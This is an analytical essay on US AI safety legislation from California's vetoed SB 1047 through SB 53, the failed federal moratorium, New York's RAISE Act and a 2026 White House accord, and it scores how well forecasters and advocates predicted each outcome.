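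Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety plan. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was following the plan. SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers, required reports of safety incidents, and let the state's attorney general sue. Firms that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

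According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum fine would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

The bill's three sponsors were an arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction; Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers; and a progressive economic group that wanted the state to plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added that provision to the bill. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a filmmaker's notes, describes Anthropic as caught between safety-minded employees and its investor Amazon, which disliked the bill's checks on customers. Anthropic eventually said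 the bill was good on balance.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called its restrictions "unworkable". Many start-up founders feared it would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify. The filmmaker found that some of their claims were false, including one that developers would need a kill switch for copies they no longer controlled. But the bill would have exposed Meta to more liability for releasing such models, so the fear had some basis. The filmmaker also traced how Andreessen Horowitz's arguments reappeared in an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then in a letter from members of Congress, and then in a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

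### The veto and the forecasts

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

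Most supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation for his veto. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, and he blamed rich donors close to the governor. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. The evidence about Newsom's motives is circumstantial, and he may have had several.

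The veto was fairly predictable. Californian governors veto about 15 percent of the bills they receive, and *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why a prediction market put the chance so much higher. One commenter replied that it was 80 percent and another said 60 percent, reasoning that Newsom wanted to be president and needed national Democrats and technology donors, and that it was very unusual for Pelosi to denounce a state bill. Several Democrats had also avoided voting, which one commenter took as a polite no.

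On 17 September Newsom said he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry. Its chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Three days later, the play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* on Manifold listed a 75 percent chance of a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill, so that forecast had a squared error of 0.06. A 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25, and a forecast at the 15 percent base rate for vetoes would have scored 0.72.

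So some people inside the movement judged the governor correctly, and the campaign's weakness was its lack of influence rather than foresight. Supporters made more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, according to *SB 1047 Was Vetoed but Public Commentary Now Can Assist*. They could also cite a poll, worded jointly by a pro-regulation polling group and one of the bill's critics, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. But few voters would have changed their vote over it. The bill's large majorities in the legislature were also little help against a veto, because an override takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and no Californian legislature had overridden a veto for over 40 years. Alexander concluded that the opponents had spent decades building political influence, while his side had barely existed that long.

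### Would the bill have hurt the industry?

Opponents also predicted that SB 1047 would devastate Californian AI, and Alexander and Mowshowitz tested this against share prices. If investors gave the bill a one in three chance of becoming law, roughly what a market showed the day before the veto, and thought it would cut a company's value by 30 percent, the share price would already have been 10 percent lower. The veto should then have raised it by about 11 percent. If investors expected a loss of only 1 percent, the rise would have been a third of a percent, too small to notice.

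After the veto, four large AI-related stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the wider market. This is good evidence that the bill would not have devastated the industry, but weak evidence that it would not have imposed a modest cost. Start-ups have no public share price, but Alexander argued that serious harm to them would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips. The safety advocates therefore seem to have judged the bill's economic effects better than the investors and trade groups who fought them.

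### A narrower law a year later

Supporters of SB 1047 expected the next round of legislation to be harsher for everyone. Mowshowitz thought the bill was probably the lightest the industry would ever get. He warned that California would instead regulate each use of AI, as the European Union does, which would burden small firms without making powerful models safer. Others expected unions to write the next bill.

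Dean Ball, the policy analyst and critic who had helped word the poll, gave different advice. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written for Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he suggested breaking the bill into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and predicted that "something sensible would emerge" from serious work on any of them. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024), analysts at a Washington think tank, also urged supporters to apply what they had learned from the fight to their next attempt.

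Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. It requires developers to publish safety information about powerful models before release and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Larger companies must also publish a yearly plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects whistleblowers, but Wiener had dropped the first bill's compulsory shutdown ability, pre-training rules, and audits.

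This outcome was lighter than either the hopeful or the fearful supporters had predicted. It followed Ball's advice closely, keeping two of his three pieces. A group of experts whom Newsom had appointed on the day of the veto also shaped it. Alexander had mocked that group, partly because its best-known member, Li, had opposed SB 1047. He was wrong to doubt that Newsom would sign a safety law, but he may have been right about how much regulation the governor would accept.

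Forecasters were still unsure late in the process. In August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that the effort might fail for a second year. On 13 September, about two weeks before Newsom signed, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 52 percent.

The law may do less than its supporters hoped. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a cybersecurity breach, the local news site Mission Local quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator who chairs a consumer protection committee, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Newsom's office replied that the law's design allowed for updates.

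### The fight over state laws

Federal policy changed first, and the change was easy to foresee. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to cancel the order, and Mowshowitz warned in his review of the SB 1047 veto that cancelling it would leave only voluntary commitments. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

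In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have spared only general laws and those meant to help AI spread. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal funding. More than 1,000 state bills were at stake, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*.

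Few dated probabilities exist for this moratorium, but advocates' comments show how their expectations changed. Mowshowitz recalled in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that most people had expected the moratorium to violate a rule that limits what a budget bill can contain. The moratorium survived the rule, and for a while it looked likely to pass. On 29 June two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, agreed to a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and faces.

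The next day an AI policy newsletter said that the AI safety movement kept "losing every single major policy fight", but the movement won one within 24 hours. Lawyers at LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, had found that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and campaign groups sent their analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the activist Mike Davis reportedly pressed her too. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

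The final vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Mowshowitz accepted an account from Neil Chilson, a supporter of the moratorium, that senators voted together to save face once the provision was lost. Until then, the contest had been over the votes of a handful of Republicans. That may be why the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat* (2025) describes the moratorium as "narrowly defeated" despite the lopsided vote.

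Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* admitted the misjudgement but doubted that the victory belonged to AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to compromise as long as children and musicians kept their protection. The article argued that a moratorium blocking only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Mowshowitz agreed that hardly any of the decisive opponents had mentioned catastrophic risk. He thought a few defectors with assorted complaints were enough to defeat a bad bill, whereas passing a good one takes people who agree on its purpose.

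Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill. LawAI judged this unlikely to succeed, and it failed. The investor-written State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* had forecast that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws. He did so on 11 December 2025, but the order did not try to ban those laws outright. It created a task force to challenge them in court and left state laws on child safety alone.

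A week or so later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law modelled partly on SB 1047. The legislature's version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's fines. Forecasters had given the act a 59 percent chance of becoming law in Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

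### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the second anniversary of Newsom's veto, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

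The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

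| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fate | Vetoed in 2024 | Law since 2025 | Signed in 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| Outside safety audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
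| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | None |

Wiener gave up compulsory audits to get a law passed, and a year later the White House accord included audits as a non-binding promise. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fought the earlier bill that would have made audits compulsory. A promise is much easier to abandon when there are no penalties for breaking it, and Anthropic had dropped most of its commitment to pause in February. After the 2024 veto, Wiener had warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

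Few people seem to have predicted this turn. The forecasting sites mostly asked about binding rules. In January 2026 Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of a new federal safety requirement that year at 37 percent, and by May another copy of the question stood at 26 percent. A voluntary accord does not seem to count, so the falling forecast may prove right. But anyone who took it to mean that the administration would do nothing about safety in 2026 was wrong. The question left out voluntary agreements, which governments often make with industries they do not want to regulate. Biden had obtained similar promises, including outside testing, from seven AI companies in July 2023.

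### Mistakes about politics and mistakes about technology

The advocates' clearest mistakes were political. They hoped that SB 1047's popularity would protect it. They were too pessimistic about Newsom's willingness to sign a narrower bill, and also about the states' power to regulate, which they did not see until the last day that populist Republicans would save.

Newsom's critics also made a technical mistake. Alexander had dismissed the worry about small models, but three months after the veto the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading American models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, roughly an eighteenth of SB 1047's cost threshold. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered the model. Whatever his motives, Newsom's stated reason for the veto had more technical merit than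 his critics allowed. SB 53 has the same weakness because it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

In warning that AI systems would soon be able to do serious damage, the advocates were more accurate than opponents who thought the danger remote. Mission Local reported that several incidents involving systems at Anthropic and Meta became public after OpenAI's disclosure. These incidents support the warnings about hacking more than those about mass casualties.

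Ball reached a similar view from the other side of the SB 1047 debate. In Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*, a review of 2025, he wrote that technology is "the easiest part to predict" in AI and that the public's reaction is the hard part. He compared the groups that defeated SB 1047 with those that defeated the moratorium, each a sudden alliance of people who had not known in advance that they shared an interest. Ball had worked in the White House during the moratorium fight, so access to officials did not make the reaction easy to predict.

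### Who judged better

Four of the forecasts can be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* supplies the one on Congress, from May 2025.

| Question | Chance given to what happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom rejects SB 1047 | 75% | 0.06 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 52% | 0.23 |
| Congress passes no law regulating AI in 2025 | 96% | 0.00 |
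| New York's RAISE Act becomes law | 59% | 0.17 |

The average squared error is about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50 percent. That is respectable, but four questions are too few to establish skill, and the one about Congress was easy because most proposed laws fail. Forecasters were least accurate on the two state laws that passed, whose chances they underestimated.

Industry lobbyists had a mixed record. They correctly judged that one governor was easier to persuade than a legislature, but a year later they backed a ten-year moratorium that drew opposition from governors, musicians, parents' groups and part of Trump's own movement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes that the moratorium collapsed despite months of lobbying. The journalist behind Transformer had followed the fight closely and still misjudged it the day before the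 vote. LawAI's lawyers did best. They found the flaw in Blackburn's compromise and correctly doubted the defence-bill attempt, so in this case the AI governance field's own specialists judged well.

No political scientist seems to have published a dated forecast of any of these votes. Baobao Zhang, who contributed to Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, commented on the moratorium after its defeat. But political science had a useful theory in James Q. Wilson's 1980 classification of policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a law would burden a few firms and benefit everyone slightly, the firms have much more reason to organise than the public does, so it usually passes only with a skilled champion and often after a scandal. SB 1047 fits that description. The moratorium would have benefited a few firms at the expense of many people. Such policies tend to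 succeed as long as nobody notices, but people who had already organised over children's safety and music noticed this one.

Someone applying the theory in 2024 would have had reason to expect trouble for SB 1047, but not to expect Blackburn to change her mind overnight. The theory is also easier to apply once the result is known.

### Money, staff and allies

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign committee with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Cryptocurrency companies had already spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections through a similar committee.

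Advocates of regulation responded with their own fundraising. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started a rival network called Public First and hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy arm in February 2026. The earlier defeat of Bankman-Fried's candidate in Oregon suggested that money alone may not achieve much for either side.

The advocates also hired people with political experience. Brad Carson, the Democrat behind Public First, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the moratorium. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which aims separate advertisements at the left and the right. The companies were hiring too, and OpenAI announced three new staff members in Washington in the week of the moratorium vote.

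The largest change was in the advocates' choice of allies. Before the SB 1047 fight, Alexander had assumed the left would never ally with people worried about extinction. He was surprised when socialist magazines covered the bill sympathetically, and he came to think opposing large technology companies had earned his side some trust. Ball had urged the movement not to ally with unions and campaigners against misinformation, but by 2025 it was working with child-safety groups, the music industry and Trump's populist supporters.

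These allies want very different things. Ball warned at the end of 2025 that their shared fight against the moratorium could turn them against any federal law that overrides state rules. Many safety advocates would accept such a law if it set strict national standards, and they may have to persuade their new allies to do the same.
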